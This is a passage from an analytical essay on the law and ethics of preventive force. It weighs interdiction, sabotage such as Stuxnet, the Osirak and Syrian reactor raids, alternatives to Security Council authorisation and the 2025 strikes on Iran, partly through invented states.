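If Norland orders equipment from abroad, Estmark may want to seize it on the way. On the high seas, a merchant ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies. The law of the sea lets a foreign warship board it on a few grounds, such as piracy, the slave trade or lack of nationality, but not for carrying weapon parts. Without a mandate, Estmark needs the flag state's consent or must wait until the ship enters the port of a country that will search it.

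In December 2002 Spanish forces in the Arabian Sea boarded the *So San*, a ship flying no flag, and found fifteen North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen had bought them, and no law forbade the sale, so the United States let the ship go. A few months later President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to use their existing powers to stop such cargoes. The United States also made agreements with Panama, Liberia and other states that register many ships, so that it could get consent within hours to board their vessels.

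In the best-known successful interdiction, the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed in October 2003 to divert the ship to Italy, so it did not have to be boarded at sea. Officials there removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programmes two months later, but it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since the spring, so the seizure may have hastened the decision without causing it.

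A mistaken search does limited damage. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The incident infuriated China, but nobody died. The risk is much greater if a navy fires on a ship that refuses to stop, or blockades a coast. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a blockade of another state's ports.

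Interdiction works best on programmes that still need bulky foreign equipment. It would do little against Norland's pathogen, which fits in a vial, or Velda's reactor, which is almost finished.

### Sabotage and Stuxnet

Sabotage that does serious damage is a use of force, but computer code has made the boundary harder to draw. Switching off a laboratory's booking system for a day causes no physical damage. If Norland has breached its treaty, Estmark might defend such an operation as a countermeasure, though keeping it secret is hard to reconcile with the duty to give notice. Stuxnet, by contrast, is the leading example of code that wrecks machinery.

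In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that spread through Windows machines until it found controllers running a particular arrangement of motors. That arrangement matched the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The worm drove the motors far above their normal speed for a few minutes, waited several weeks, then slowed them almost to a stop, and it hid these changes from the operators. Many accounts, including the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Preemptive and Preventive Wars*, attribute Stuxnet to Israel and the United States, neither of which has formally admitted responsibility.

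The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, probably because of the worm. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that internal American estimates put the delay at eighteen months to two years, which some experts inside and outside the government thought too high. Iran's total output of enriched uranium continued to grow. The British-based researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the attack may have helped Iran in the long run by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then corrected.

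Stuxnet was a use of force by the usual test, which the International Court of Justice bases on an operation's scale and effects. It broke a thousand centrifuges, and the same damage would plainly count as force if commandos had done it. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was an act of force but disagreed on whether it was also an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to defend itself by force. Iran did not claim that right, and its president admitted only to problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

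Stuxnet apparently killed nobody, which makes it far easier to defend than a bombing raid that would have caused the same delay. It spread to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but did little damage outside Natanz. Estmark should not assume that its own sabotage would be as precise. Its secret service wants to disable ventilation that helps keep Norland's pathogen inside the building. A successful operation could cause the release that Estmark fears, and because the sabotage is meant to look like an accident, nobody would warn the people living nearby.

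Secrecy can also prevent escalation, because a government that has not been publicly humiliated may choose not to retaliate. This isn't guaranteed, though, and hackers whom American prosecutors linked to Iran attacked the websites of American banks in the years after Stuxnet. Secrecy also removes the checks on Estmark, because no parliament debates the plan, no ally tests the evidence, and the public may never learn if the intelligence was wrong.

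### The raid on Osirak

In the mid-1970s France sold Iraq a research reactor that the French called Osirak. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and the reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, was under IAEA inspection. Israel believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Saboteurs, widely assumed to be Israeli, damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse in April 1979. An Egyptian scientist working for the Iraqi programme was murdered in Paris the following year. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, but did little damage.

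McMahan sets out the main points in Israel's favour. Iraq had so much oil that it hardly needed nuclear electricity. It had refused to sign the armistice agreements of 1949 and was still officially at war with Israel. He also quotes an official Baghdad newspaper as saying that the reactor was meant for use against the "Zionist enemy". Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have scattered radioactive material, so Israel thought it had only a few months left to strike.

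The heads of Israel's foreign intelligence service and of military intelligence opposed the raid, as did Shimon Peres, then leader of the opposition. Prime Minister Menachem Begin went ahead, three weeks before an election. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s flew across Jordanian and Saudi territory and destroyed the reactor in about two minutes.

The Israelis chose a Sunday, when they expected the French engineers to be away. That probably saved many lives, which counts in Israel's favour, but McMahan is wrong that it prevented all casualties. By most accounts one engineer, Damien Chaussepied, died along with the ten Iraqi soldiers. To defend the raid, McMahan therefore has to explain why those eleven people were liable to be killed, or why the danger was great enough to override their rights.

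On 19 June the Security Council condemned the raid in Resolution 487, which described it as a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections. The resolution called on Israel to refrain from such attacks in future and to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. It also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and to "appropriate redress". It imposed no sanctions, which the United States would have vetoed. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, based her vote on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means, so even Israel's closest ally thought the raid failed the test of necessity.

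Begin announced that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy that became known as the Begin Doctrine. Its defenders point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, then US Defense Secretary, later thanked the commander of Israel's air force for making the American task in the Gulf War much easier. The raid did close Iraq's plutonium route. France first offered to rebuild the reactor, then wanted to supply fuel that Iraq could not use in a weapon, and never rebuilt it.

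Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, concludes instead that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. According to the summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq's nuclear programme was drifting before the raid, political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", and the reactor was poorly designed for making one. Other sceptics add that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had been caught making plutonium.

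Two pieces of evidence complicate her account. Iraqi engineers were asking about magnets for enriching uranium two years before the raid, and records captured in 2003 show that Saddam was already talking about the advantages of having a bomb in any war with Israel. But these enquiries and ambitions did not amount to a programme. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who had sent an engineer to CERN, was under arrest when the Israelis struck, and the regime freed him a few months later to lead the secret effort.

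The raid on Osirak therefore did not stop Iraq. It probably turned a vague ambition into a priority, and it certainly moved the work out of inspectors' sight. The war of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with the reactor, so one can still argue that Iraq would have built a bomb sooner with it. But this claim is much weaker than the one usually made for the raid, and it is a poor basis for a doctrine.

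### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American officials said the following April that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. The reaction was much quieter than in 1981.

| | Osirak, 1981 | Syria, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor | Declared, built by France and under inspection | Secret and undeclared |
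| Israel's account | Announced and defended the raid the next day | Did not admit it until 2018 |
| The target's response | Took the case to the Security Council | Protested at the intrusion, denied having a reactor and cleared the site |
| The Security Council | Unanimous condemnation | No resolution |
| Afterwards | A large secret weapons programme | No known attempt to rebuild |

Syria could not complain about the loss of a reactor without admitting that it had built one in secret, in breach of its agreement with the IAEA. Israel's silence also made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Most Arab governments said nothing, but ElBaradei, who still headed the IAEA, objected that Israel had bombed the site before raising questions about it. His inspectors found traces of uranium when they visited in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely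 been a reactor.

The silence is weak evidence for some writers' view that the law is changing, because Israel claimed no legal right at the time that other states could have accepted. But the contrast with 1981 suggests that governments judge a strike on a hidden facility less harshly than one on a site that inspectors can visit.

As a military operation, this was the most successful strike on a nuclear programme so far. Syria's programme depended on one isolated building and on foreign help, and a civil war began there less than four years later. Estmark could not count on the same conditions. Even in Syria's case, the need for the raid was disputed. President George W. Bush had refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the site, because his intelligence agencies were sure that it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. He preferred to expose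 the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it under inspection, but nobody tried this before Israel bombed it.

### Sixteen attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, and compares peacetime strikes with attacks during wars. It counts cases in which a state tried to delay the development of a nuclear bomb by using force against a facility connected with a weapons programme. The wartime cases include the Allied operations against the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany, and Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s.

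The peacetime attacks appear to have delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers missed, or did not know where the important buildings were. In January 1991 American planners listed two nuclear targets in Iraq. UN inspectors later found more than twenty sites, including sixteen main facilities, and could destroy those the planners had not known about.

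Sixteen attacks are too few for precise estimates, and they are not a random sample. States strike when they expect to succeed, and the two peacetime raids on reactors, in 1981 and 2007, hit single buildings above ground. In an earlier statistical study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack or consider attacking another state's nuclear programme if they have fought that state before, if its government is highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies conflict. Such enemies may be the most determined to rebuild. Kreps and Fuhrmann warned in 2011 that many of the conditions behind past successes were missing in Iran.

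The legality of a strike can conflict with its effectiveness. The strikes that delayed a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when they are hardest to justify in law. By the time the threat is imminent, the state has usually dispersed, hidden or buried the most important parts of its programme. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from International Security, adds that a strike may halt a programme for a time, yet push an advanced state to work harder and in secret, and give the attacker a false sense of security.

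### How to test necessity

The natural measure of a strike is how long it delays the programme. Suppose Velda is three years from a bomb and the raid would destroy five years of work. If Velda then doubles its effort, it will make up the five years in two and a half. The delay is worthwhile only if it leaves time for something useful, such as a change of ruler, an agreement or better defences. If Estmark has no plan for those years, it will probably have to bomb again, and should count the deaths from every later raid as part of the harm done by the first.

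The risk that a raid will provoke the target depends on how committed the target already is to building a bomb. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state with a new reactor has a 40 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb, and a 90 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years if it does. The chance of a bomb is 36 per cent. A raid cuts the chance of success to 50 per cent but makes the government 80 per cent likely to try, so the chance of a bomb rises to 40 per cent. Braut-Hegghammer's account of Iraq follows this pattern. Velda is already openly seeking a bomb, so a raid cannot make it decide to start, but would lower its chance of success from 90 to 50 per cent. The risk of provocation is therefore a stronger objection to early strikes, which do the most technical damage, than to later ones.

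Bombs also leave most of the knowledge intact. Engineers who have built one centrifuge plant can build another, and they will make fewer mistakes. Killing the engineers destroys more knowledge than bombing their workplace, but it makes people the target, and their documents and colleagues would remain. The problem is worse in biology, because Norland could keep copies of its pathogen in any hospital freezer and start again in a building that would not stand out in satellite images. A nuclear programme needs large, expensive facilities to make plutonium or enriched uranium, and these may be hard to replace once destroyed.

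An attack may drive out the inspectors who know most about the programme. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and American analysts were without their best source until inspectors returned in 2002. Iran also cut back its cooperation with inspectors after the strikes of June 2025. If Norland admits any inspectors, Estmark should weigh the information it would lose against the benefits of a raid.

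Other governments will also judge their own safety by which states are attacked. They have a reason to hide their reactors if inspected ones are bombed, and to build a bomb quickly if only states without one are attacked. The Syrian case suggests that an attacker can limit this effect by striking only what a state has hidden, but even that gives other governments a reason to bury their facilities deeper.

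Estmark does not have to try every milder measure before it can call a raid necessary. It may skip one that would plainly fail, such as trying to intercept something as small as a vial, and it need not wait for sanctions that would take ten years to work if the pathogen will be ready in two. But it must explain what it expects each measure to achieve and why that is not enough, and it must judge the raid as pessimistically as the alternatives. For Norland, the obvious untried measure is an offer to lift specific sanctions in return for continuous inspection of the laboratories. Estmark would lose a few weeks if Norland refused, but it would gain evidence. If Norland accepted, inspectors could search the freezers, which bombing could not do reliably.

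## Who may decide when the Security Council does not

Norland has now refused Estmark's offer to lift sanctions in return for continuous inspection. Estmark still has no mandate, because Norland's ally vetoed the proposal for inspections backed by force. Estmark's foreign minister says that someone else may decide because the Council has failed to, while Norland's foreign minister says that the Council did decide when it rejected the proposal.

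### What a veto shows

A veto alone does not show that the case for intervention is weak, because a permanent member may also use it to protect an ally whatever the evidence. In March 2003 the United States and Britain withdrew a draft resolution on Iraq because France threatened a veto and they could not find nine votes. Those who doubted that Iraq had banned weapons turned out to be right. But the Council has also failed to act when it should have. In *Beyond Preemption*, the American foreign policy scholar Ivo Daalder (2007) criticises it for doing nothing during the genocide in Rwanda and for refusing to take up North Korea's breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until after North Korea had tested a bomb.

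A veto can be wise even when the case for intervention is strong. The political scientist Inis Claude, whom Buchanan and Keohane quote in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". He thought the Council should be unable to act when the great powers are sharply divided, because acting could lead to war between them. If Norland's ally would fight to defend it, blocking the raid might save more lives than the pathogen threatens.

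Outsiders can learn something from the votes if they discount any that would have been the same whatever the evidence. If the ally would veto any resolution against Norland, its veto is not evidence about the laboratories. For the same reason, Estmark should not count the votes of states that depend on trade with it. Estmark could learn more by proposing inspections without the threat of force. An ally that doubts the evidence or fears a war has little reason to veto such inspections, but an ally that is shielding Norland does have a reason.

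No such test works when the suspect is a permanent member. As Johnstone (2024) points out, the UN's structure prevents the Council from authorising military action against any of the five, so nothing can be inferred from its silence about their programmes.

### A case in advance and a review afterwards

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed the best-known substitute for a Council decision. They dislike the present rules for two reasons, which Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, sets out. A veto can stop a justified attack for bad reasons, and if the Council approves an unjustified one, nobody has to answer for it. Their procedure runs as follows:

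1. **Threshold.** Someone must be planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. The usual tests of a just war, such as proportionality, also apply.
2. **Contract.** The state that wants to attack signs a contract with a diverse group of other states, which commits it to the remaining steps.
3. **Case in advance.** It presents its evidence to the Security Council, where states that doubt the need for force can question it about the alternatives.
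4. **Review.** After the attack, an impartial body investigates whether the attacker's statements were accurate and its actions proportionate. It judges the statements of the states that opposed the attack too.
5. **Penalties.** If the review goes against the attacker, the attacker faces sanctions. If it shows that the attack was justified, the states that opposed it may face them instead.
6. **Fallback.** If the Council blocks the attack, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which runs its own hearing and its own review.

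An attacker with a veto could use it to block an unfavourable report. Buchanan and Keohane borrow a solution from Thomas Franck. The Charter exempts procedural questions from the veto, so the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the reviewers, their report and any penalties as procedural. Nine of the fifteen votes would then be enough. But in 1945 the permanent members also claimed a veto over whether a question is procedural, so they would have to give up the veto on reviews before knowing whose war the first review would examine.

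A strong state might also promise compensation and then refuse to pay. To prevent this, it would place assets in escrow with a neutral party until the review is over. The United States and Iran used such an arrangement in 1981 to settle the hostage crisis. If the attacker has occupied the country and the review finds the attack unjustified, the attacker must still feed and protect the population but loses most of its power to make decisions there.

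The deposit would also make honest warnings easier to believe. Buchanan and Keohane cite the economist George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones distrust every seller. A seller who offers a guarantee is easier to trust because he will lose money if the car breaks down.

### Who would pay for a false alarm

Suppose Estmark follows the whole procedure (all figures here are invented). It deposits $3 billion, is blocked by a veto in the Council, and wins the coalition's approval. Its raid kills forty people and destroys the complex, which the reviewers find was a vaccine factory. They value the buildings and equipment at $900 million, the claims of the injured and bereaved at $100 million, and the lost vaccines at $500 million. They also find that Estmark's ministers had hidden a dissenting report from their own scientists, and the Council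 adds a $750 million penalty for this.

| | Norland was making vaccines | Norland was breeding a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Estmark | Loses $2.25 billion of its deposit and gets $750 million back | Gets its whole deposit back |
| Coalition members that backed the raid | Answer for their own statements, and may face sanctions if they took part | Owe nothing |
| The permanent member that vetoed it | Owes nothing | May have to help pay for reconstruction or supply peacekeepers |
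| Norland | Receives $1.5 billion in compensation | Receives no compensation from Estmark |

The deposit gives Estmark's cabinet a reason to check its evidence. If a single warning makes it only one-third likely that Norland is breeding a weapon, Estmark's expected loss is $1.5 billion. Three independent warnings, which in the earlier example raised the probability to 91 per cent, would cut the expected loss to about $200 million.

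The review can establish whether the pathogen existed, but not whether Norland would have released it or let it escape. Estmark would therefore get its money back if it was right about the laboratory, even if the pathogen would never have left the building. The raid might also destroy the evidence, as American missiles did in Sudan. A sensible rule would make Estmark pay if the reviewers can't tell whether the pathogen existed, since Estmark chose to bomb the laboratory.

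Penalising opponents is a worse idea than penalising attackers. A small state on the Council cannot verify Estmark's intelligence, and if it might be penalised for voting no, it will probably abstain. The procedure needs sceptics to question the case, and this rule would discourage them.

### Objections and replies

Most critics doubt that such rules would restrain a powerful state. Banta cites Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, who argues that a body able to bind the participants would have to be almost a world sovereign. Escrow ensures that a state pays once it has joined, but can't make it join. And $3 billion wouldn't deter a government prepared to spend hundreds of billions on a war.

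Buchanan replies that powerful states have reasons to accept the rules because they want to be believed and want allies, while weaker states would join to restrain the powerful ones. *The Preventive Use of Force* adds a financial incentive. Other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, whereas the United States was at first paying over 80 per cent of the cost of the 2003 war, which the Council had not approved. The comparison is suggestive, but in 1991 Saudi Arabia was in danger and Kuwait was under occupation, so both had their own reasons to pay.

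The coalition of democracies has attracted sharper criticism. The international relations scholar Peter Sutch objects that it would give some states "special governance rights" in a legal order that treats states as equals. Daalder, who defends a similar coalition, thinks that who supports an action matters as much as how many do. He asks whether efforts to stop the slaughter in Darfur would lack legitimacy because Sudan, China, Iran, Russia and North Korea opposed them. This is a good reply to anyone who merely counts votes, but it is less persuasive about weapons programmes, where the dispute is usually over facts. Democracies have been wrong about such facts, and they split over Iraq, as Daalder acknowledges.

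By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had turned against the coalition they had proposed. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* argues that democratic leaders answer to their own voters, so they may discount what a war does to foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane thought that hearings and reviews could reduce this bias, but not the damage that a rival to the Council would do. Russia and China would probably treat the coalition as an alliance against them. They might close their airspace to it, press their client states to do the same, and stop cooperating on trade and climate change. One of the two had heard Chinese participants at meetings in Shanghai and Beijing condemn the idea at length. A draft treaty for one such coalition also obliged its members not to use force against each other, which exempted them from the intervention they proposed for others.

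Banta argues that both Buchanan and Keohane's scheme and a similar one by the political scientist Michael Doyle neglect what happens after the war. He considers how the 2003 invasion of Iraq would have gone under their procedures, and concludes that they would not have reduced the later harm enough to make the invasion proportionate. People attacked for something their government might do one day have good reason to resent it, even if the case for attacking was first heard at the UN. The criticism applies mainly to wars that overthrow a government. Estmark plans a single raid, though it cannot be sure that Norland will not retaliate.

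Some critics see merit in such a system. Henry Shue thinks it could help break the circle of mutual fear between rivals. David Luban agrees with its general direction but notes that the institutions for it do not exist. In their reply to Lee, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane maintain that the right institutional process could justify preventive force, but a process cannot answer Lee's objection about liability.

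### Other sources of authority

Estmark does not have to invent a new system. States have tried several other routes, and lawyers have proposed more.

| Route | Who decides | On what evidence | What stops abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The General Assembly | Two-thirds of the members voting | What states are willing to show in public | The size of the majority, and the fact that the Assembly can only recommend |
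| A regional organisation | Neighbouring states, under their own rules | Members' intelligence and local knowledge | The Charter's demand for Council approval, if anyone enforces it |
| Approval after the fact | The Council or a regional body | What the attacker found | The risk that approval never comes |
| A treaty body without a veto | A large majority of the treaty's members | Reports by the treaty's inspectors | The large majority, and a remit limited to one treaty |
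| Consent in advance | Guarantor states chosen by the state that consents | Whether the conditions in the contract have been met | The right to withdraw consent, and the Council's power to cancel the contract |

In its Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, the General Assembly claimed the power to take up a matter at once and recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. The Soviet delegate had by then returned to the Council and begun to veto resolutions on Korea. States have used the procedure many times, including in March 2022, when 141 of them condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

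The resolution lets the Assembly recommend armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not in response to a mere threat. A secret laboratory is at most a threat, so the Assembly's own rule would allow it to recommend sanctions on Norland but not a raid. In *A Next Rwanda?*, Flood, a retired American diplomat, proposes a similar limit. Flood would let the Assembly authorise force to stop mass killing or a transfer of nuclear weapons to terrorists, but would leave force against a state's illegal nuclear programme to the Council alone.

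An Assembly vote would still be useful to Estmark's treasury, although it would not make an unlawful freeze of Norland's reserves lawful. A two-thirds majority would show that many states with no stake in the dispute thought Norland had a case to answer, and it would encourage more of them to join the sanctions.

The leading precedent for authorisation by a regional organisation is the American quarantine of Cuba. On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The next day the Organization of American States (OAS) recommended that its members take all measures needed to keep the weapons out, including armed force, and the quarantine began on 24 October. The State Department's lawyers based their case on the OAS recommendation rather than on self-defence,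 partly because they did not want other states to copy a broad self-defence claim.

Article 53 of the Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. Lawyers defending the quarantine of Cuba argued that it was not enforcement action, because the OAS had only recommended it. They also argued that the Council had in effect allowed it by discussing it without condemning it. This second argument would let a permanent member authorise whatever it likes, since it can veto any condemnation, as the United States could have done here.

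The better defence of the quarantine is how the Americans carried it out. They showed other governments photographs of the missile sites, chose a measure that let ordinary cargo through, and left time to negotiate. The quarantine is a much weaker model for judging a suspected state fairly, because the OAS had excluded Cuba's government from its work nine months earlier.

Daalder sees an advantage in regional decisions because the states that would suffer from a bad war are often the ones voting on it. He also points out that a dominant member may control the organisation, as Russia does the Commonwealth of Independent States, and that much of Asia has no suitable body. A pathogen could also spread well beyond any one region. If Estmark is the strongest state in its own neighbourhood, outsiders would learn little from a favourable vote there.

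**Approval after the fact.** The Council can approve an intervention after it has begun, as it did with the West African force in Liberia. Flood would rely on this for mass killing, allowing a state to act alone if others are too slow, provided that it promptly asks the proper body for approval. The evidence is often better by then, because inspectors can enter the suspected site. But a government that guessed correctly could gain the same approval as one that had investigated carefully, and the Council's refusal would not help people killed in raids that found nothing. A permanent member that intervenes also benefits from the wait for approval, because it can veto any condemnation in the meantime.

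**A treaty body without a veto.** The American law professor David Koplow argues that states will not give up their nuclear weapons if one permanent member of the Security Council could later stop the others from acting against a cheat. *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (Koplow 2016) therefore proposes that a disarmament treaty set up its own enforcement body, in which a large majority of the members, or of an executive council, could authorize force against a violator. A future agreement to restrict superintelligence would face much the same veto problem.

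Two rules are obstacles to a treaty body that could authorise force against its members without the Security Council. Article 103 says that the Charter prevails over any other treaty, and a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory rule, such as the ban on force, is void. Koplow calls it a close case but concludes that such a body could be lawful because its members would have consented to it. States often accept limits that nobody could impose on them, but it is much less certain that they can irrevocably consent to being attacked.

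Koplow's body would have two advantages over a coalition of democracies. Its members would all run the same risk of becoming its target, and its inspectors would supply evidence that did not come from the accuser. But it would do nothing about Velda, which never signs such treaties. The nuclear powers would also have to give up, in these cases, the protection their veto now gives them.

**Consent in advance.** In their 2011 article, Buchanan and Keohane replaced the coalition with a "precommitment regime". A democratic government would sign a contract allowing named states to intervene if, for example, soldiers overthrew it. The signatories would register the contract with the UN, and nine members of the Council could vote to cancel it, with no veto. An elected government could withdraw its consent at any time, but coup leaders could not.

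Buchanan and Keohane designed this contract for coups and massacres, and it does not suit weapons programmes well. In a weapons programme, unlike in a coup, the people who would like to revoke the contract are usually the ones who signed it. Norland's government could consent to intervention and then withdraw its consent before it began to cheat. The contract would therefore be useful only if it were irrevocable, which raises Koplow's difficulty again.

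Advance consent can also outlast the trust that produced it. In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and Turkish troops are still there.

States have already consented to inspection, which is far safer than consenting to force. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. A suspect state therefore cannot rely on one ally to veto the inspection. No member has yet used the procedure, which suggests that governments fear the political consequences of accusing each other, or having to admit inspectors in return.

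### What officials and experts would accept

A new procedure needs more than a good design, because states that reject it will not cooperate with its decisions. In 2003 the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, began a three-year series of workshops on when force is legitimate. The participants were officials, scholars, and legal and military experts from Europe, Russia, China, Latin America, South Asia, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Daalder reports that their views depended heavily on the purpose of the force:

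- **Terrorism.** Participants widely agreed that force could be an appropriate response, even pre-emptively. The Russian workshop, held weeks after the school siege at Beslan, was especially firm. South Asians accepted such force as legitimate but increasingly doubted that it worked.
- **Atrocities.** Europeans, Africans and Americans supported intervention to stop widespread abuses. Mexicans, Russians and most South Asians saw it as interference.
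- **Weapons programmes.** Nobody could find a position that all would accept, and even Americans and Europeans disagreed with each other. Discussing the dire consequences of an Iranian bomb did not produce agreement on pre-emptive action, let alone preventive war.

Chinese participants were more flexible than their government's official position. They cared more about whether a state's past behaviour suggested it would use weapons than about whether it had acquired them. They also indicated that in 2003 Beijing would probably have supported strikes on Iraq on the scale of the four-day bombing of December 1998.

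Most participants from outside the United States wanted the Security Council to decide. Some were sympathetic to regional organisations, but only as a second best. They would not accept that a good result alone could make an attack legitimate, though Daalder wonders whether they would have said the same if the Americans had found weapons in Iraq.

These were invited experts, not samples of public opinion, and the Iraq war influenced their discussions. But Daalder's account is easier to trust because he was arguing for a coalition of democracies and still reports findings that give the proposal little support.

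Governments at the time were more permissive about their own right to strike first. A French defence bill of September 2002 did not rule out pre-emptive action against a confirmed threat. President Vladimir Putin claimed the same right for Russia in 2003, and in 2006 Shinzo Abe, soon to be Japan's prime minister, argued that attacking North Korean missile bases could be self-defence if nothing else would stop an attack. These statements suggest that a government's view of the Council depends partly on whether it expects to be the attacker or the target. Some of them concerned imminent attacks, so they do not amount to support for preventive war.

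### Whether only the Council will do

In 2004 the UN panel on new threats concluded that no state should take preventive action without the Council, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". On this view, a blocked majority has no right to seek approval from a more sympathetic body, and the remedy for a bad Council is to improve it. Daalder and Steinberg want preventive force to remain available, but they argue in The American Interest that a single state should not decide about dangers that affect many countries, because governments perceive risk so differently.

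Buchanan and Keohane accept that the Council is legitimate but deny that it is the only institution that could be. They argue that it has repeatedly failed to authorise justified interventions against atrocities and is unlikely to improve. They also argue that states may try to build a better institution when an existing one fails in this way, and that they have a reasonable chance of succeeding without doing serious damage.

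This argument is strong for atrocities, because Rwanda is a clear example of the failure it describes, but there is no equivalent for weapons programmes. An equivalent would be a justified preventive attack that the Council blocked. Osirak is a poor candidate, Iraq in 2003 is a worse one, and even the attack on Syria's reactor came before anyone had tried inspection. The panel's position is therefore better supported for weapons programmes than for massacres. Some critics think that even the panel allowed too much. Byrne, reviewing a collection of essays on pre-emption, quotes a contributor who thought it unwise to promote preventive force at all.

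The weakness of the panel's position is that reform may never come. Two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Council, must ratify any amendment to the Charter, so each permanent member can block a limit on its own veto. The Council has grown only once, from eleven members to fifteen in 1965. Daalder doubts that enlarging it again would help, because more members would make agreement harder. He also expects agreed criteria for using force to change little while governments judge threats so differently. Anyone who says Estmark must wait for a reformed Council should therefore admit that Estmark may have to live with the danger, or reduce it by other means, for decades.

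Smaller changes don't require amending the Charter. In 2009 thirty-five states supported the Secretary-General's request that permanent members refrain from using the veto when a government is plainly failing to protect its people from atrocities. The permanent members could also promise not to veto inspections, which harm a suspected state much less than bombing does. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also met within ten working days of any veto to debate it. If Estmark now asks the Council for inspections without force and Norland's ally vetoes those too, the ally can expect other member states to ask what it thinks the inspectors would find.

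## The tests applied to the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and attacked the country again, on a much larger scale, in February 2026, both times without a Security Council mandate for force. Iran is a harder case than the invented states. Unlike Velda, it belongs to the NPT, and the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its obligations. It had also fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024. But neither the inspectors nor the American intelligence agencies had concluded that it was building a bomb.

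### Enrichment and inspection before June 2025

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors monitored those limits fully until May 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement. Iran then abandoned its commitments step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit sites a state has not declared, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. By 2025 the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made.

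Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure what they produced. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 133.8 kg more than in early February. No other state without nuclear weapons had produced uranium enriched to that level. Much of the increase in Iran's stockpile came from Fordow, a plant dug into a mountain, where Iran had changed the feed material in December 2024 and raised output to more than 34 kg a month. Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is already done by 60 per cent. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, about 42 kg of 60 per cent uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Fordow was producing enough for roughly four bombs every five months.

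The IAEA also reported, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran had not credibly explained traces of nuclear material at three undeclared sites. It judged that the sites had belonged to a secret, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 9 June, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi (2025), told the board that he could not determine whether the material was still outside inspectors' control.

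On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors check a country's nuclear material. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and faster centrifuges for Fordow. Israel attacked on the morning of 13 June, the day the IAEA had arranged to examine the new plant.

### Two attacks and an unfinished war

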